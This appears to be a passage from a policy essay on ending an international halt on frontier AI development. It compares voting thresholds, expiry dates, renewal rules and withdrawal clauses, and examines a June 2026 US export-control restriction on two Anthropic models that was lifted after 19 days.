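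If the halt instead expires unless eight members vote to renew it, the chance at 0.6 that it continues falls from 60% to 21%.

| Probability that each member favours restarting | Halt continues if ten votes are needed to restart | Halt continues if eight votes are needed to renew |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

When all fifteen members vote, the whole difference between the open-ended halt and the expiring one comes from requiring eight votes to renew. If any six members could renew the expiring halt, it would continue 60% of the time, just as the open-ended halt does, because six votes to renew leave at most nine of the ten needed to restart. The open-ended halt would likewise continue only 21% of the time if eight votes were enough to lift it. Adding an expiry date but letting six members renew the halt therefore changes much less than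 it seems.

Expiry matters by itself when members are absent, abstain, cannot meet or are reluctant to act. Suppose each member favours restarting with probability 0.6 on the evidence, but reluctance to change the default lowers the probability of voting for any motion by 0.1. If restarting takes ten votes, the chance of a restart falls from 40% to 15%. If the halt instead expires unless eight members vote to renew it, the chance that it continues falls from 21% to 5%. The same bias therefore makes the halt more likely to continue under the first rule and less likely under the second.

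A halt that expires easily may also expire when it is needed. In the earlier calculations, members misjudge a model 30% of the time. If they vote once a year on a halt on a dangerous model and decide afresh each time, there is a 23% chance that they will fail to renew it at least once in five years. If restarting the model instead takes ten votes, the chance that they will wrongly lift the halt in that time is about 2%.

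If the model is safe, the ten-vote rule leaves the needless halt in place 28% of the time after one vote. After three annual votes the figure falls to 2%, provided that members judge afresh each time. If they never change their minds, the later votes make no difference, and the chance of a permanent mistake is 28%. The main danger of the ten-vote rule is therefore that members will stop reconsidering. A bloc of six could keep the halt going for ever, whereas under the renewal rule it would need two more votes. A critic of the council should look at how long its members serve and whether anyone has to show them new evidence before each vote.

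### Ways to end a halt

Finke examined the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly cover how a country can leave, but none specifies when the treaty's purpose has been achieved. Finke therefore judges possible exit conditions for an AI agreement on four criteria: whether a condition captures the real level of risk, how easily states can verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether similar terms have worked before.

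| Way to end or relax the halt | Captures the risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness, including expert findings | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
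| A later body writes the conditions | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke weights these criteria in the order of the columns, except that leaving states free counts for more than being easy to verify.

A fixed expiry date is the simplest way to end a halt, since nobody can dispute whether the date has passed. People who want the halt to continue also have to make their case again. But the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies that expect the halt to end can spend its last year preparing for a burst of training, and they know when to lobby. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

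Renewal votes make expiry more flexible, though the result depends on who must agree. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years and could be extended by agreement for five years at a time. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, got its one extension two days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. If a renewal needs every party's consent, any one party can end the halt. Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China would sign an AI agreement, which makes 33 parties. If each were independently 95% likely to agree to an extension, the chance that all of them would agree is only 18%. Finke suggests that an extension could require the agreement of only a chosen subset.

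A panel of AI safety researchers could instead decide whether to lift the halt. Its decisions would probably follow the real risk more closely than a fixed date would, and governments could ask it to compare the chance of catastrophe with and without the halt. But states might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the panel, or be more or less cautious overall. Finke expects that states would see the panel as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join. Giving the panel a narrower task would help, such as judging whether researchers have solved specific problems that the states listed in advance. Whoever chose the panel's members could still influence how long the halt lasted.

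Published safety conditions would tell companies what to work on, but a condition precise enough to check may not measure safety well. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten different cases. None of them succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had counted the first result as proof of safety, the halt would have ended too early.

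If lifting a halt requires a period without AI incidents, someone who wants the halt to continue could cause an incident. Years without incidents under a halt are also poor evidence about what would happen without a halt, because the dangerous systems would not yet exist.

An October 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, the prohibition would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The first condition does not specify who counts as a scientist or how many must agree, so it is unclear whether one dissenting researcher in ten would prevent a broad consensus.

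The requirement for public support would be harder to meet once people were used to the prohibition. If the public behaved like the students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, a change that 60% would choose from a neutral list would get about 50% when the prohibition was the status quo. To get 60% in a real vote, it would need about 72% on the neutral list. A supporter of the statement can reply that a permanent change to everyone's life should have overwhelming support. That is reasonable if they accept that the requirement favours the prohibition.

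Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting a halt, including an alignment research field with years of success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open, and their draft treaty would last indefinitely, with no automatic end even if the conditions were met. All parties are invited to a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council can amend the treaty. If the United States and China were the Council's only members and each independently favoured lifting the halt with probability 0.6, both would agree 36% of the time, close to the example council's 40%. With five members, the chance that all would agree would fall to 8%.

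A right of withdrawal lets one country leave without waiting for the rest. Finke recommends four months' notice, mainly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members could then leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI. An easy exit may make states more willing to join, but a single departure could set off a race.

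The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. After it leaves, other countries may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. A country could leave the treaty and still be unable to restart training, so withdrawal would not protect it against a halt that had gone on too long.

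Finke's full recommendation combines several of these exits. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they might agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Finke imagines loosening the halt by gradually raising the permitted computing power, so that the parties could stop if an early increase went badly.

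The two plans have opposite fallbacks when the parties disagree. Under Finke's agreement, if the parties cannot agree on anything, training resumes and the current course continues. Under the other plan, the halt continues if the Executive Council cannot agree. Someone who thinks a launch at the wrong time would kill everyone will prefer that the halt continue, and someone who mainly fears a permanent ban will prefer that training resume. Both plans need the consent of governments that distrust each other, so disagreement may well be the most common result. The fallback therefore deserves at least as much attention as the list of safety conditions when comparing the plans.

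### Nineteen days in June 2026

In June 2026 the American government showed how a real halt can end. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "Is-Informed Letter", in this case a notice telling one company that it needed a licence. The president did not have to sign it, as he would an executive order, and nobody voted on it. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

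The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access. The requirement had no expiry date and applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

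Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's evidence is not public. Anthropic also wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible today, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. If Lutnick had demanded proof that nobody could get around the safeguards, the halt might never have ended, which is the same problem that came up in the 2023 debate.

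He accepted less than that. After two weeks he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had worked with the government to train an improved filter against the reported technique. It had also promised to look for and address security risks, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW describes.

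The episode disproves the strongest form of the permanence worry, that any halt without an end date or published conditions will last. This halt had neither, and users got the models back after 19 days. But the circumstances strongly favoured a quick end. By the company's account, hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model it was recalling, so its customers knew what they had lost. The company could identify the fault and work on a repair. And the letter restricted access to finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. A halt to training would have fewer people pressing for its end, because it would not take away a model they could already use.

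The case is even weaker evidence about voting bodies. Lutnick alone could impose and lift the halt, so in effect both thresholds were one vote. An official who favours restarting with probability 0.6 ends the halt 60% of the time, but the example council, whose members each favour restarting with that same probability, ends it only 40% of the time. The June case offers no evidence about blocs, absent members or a minority that refuses to reconsider. One case also can't show how often halts end quickly, and outsiders can't judge whether 19 days was the right length because they don't know how serious the danger was.

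Lifting the controls did not return Anthropic to its old position either. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that the exact terms of the company's commitments are secret, and that the letter ending the controls gives no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The government could therefore halt the models again as suddenly as before. A voting body with published thresholds would probably have taken longer to lift the halt, but the company would have known how many votes it needed and what could trigger another halt.
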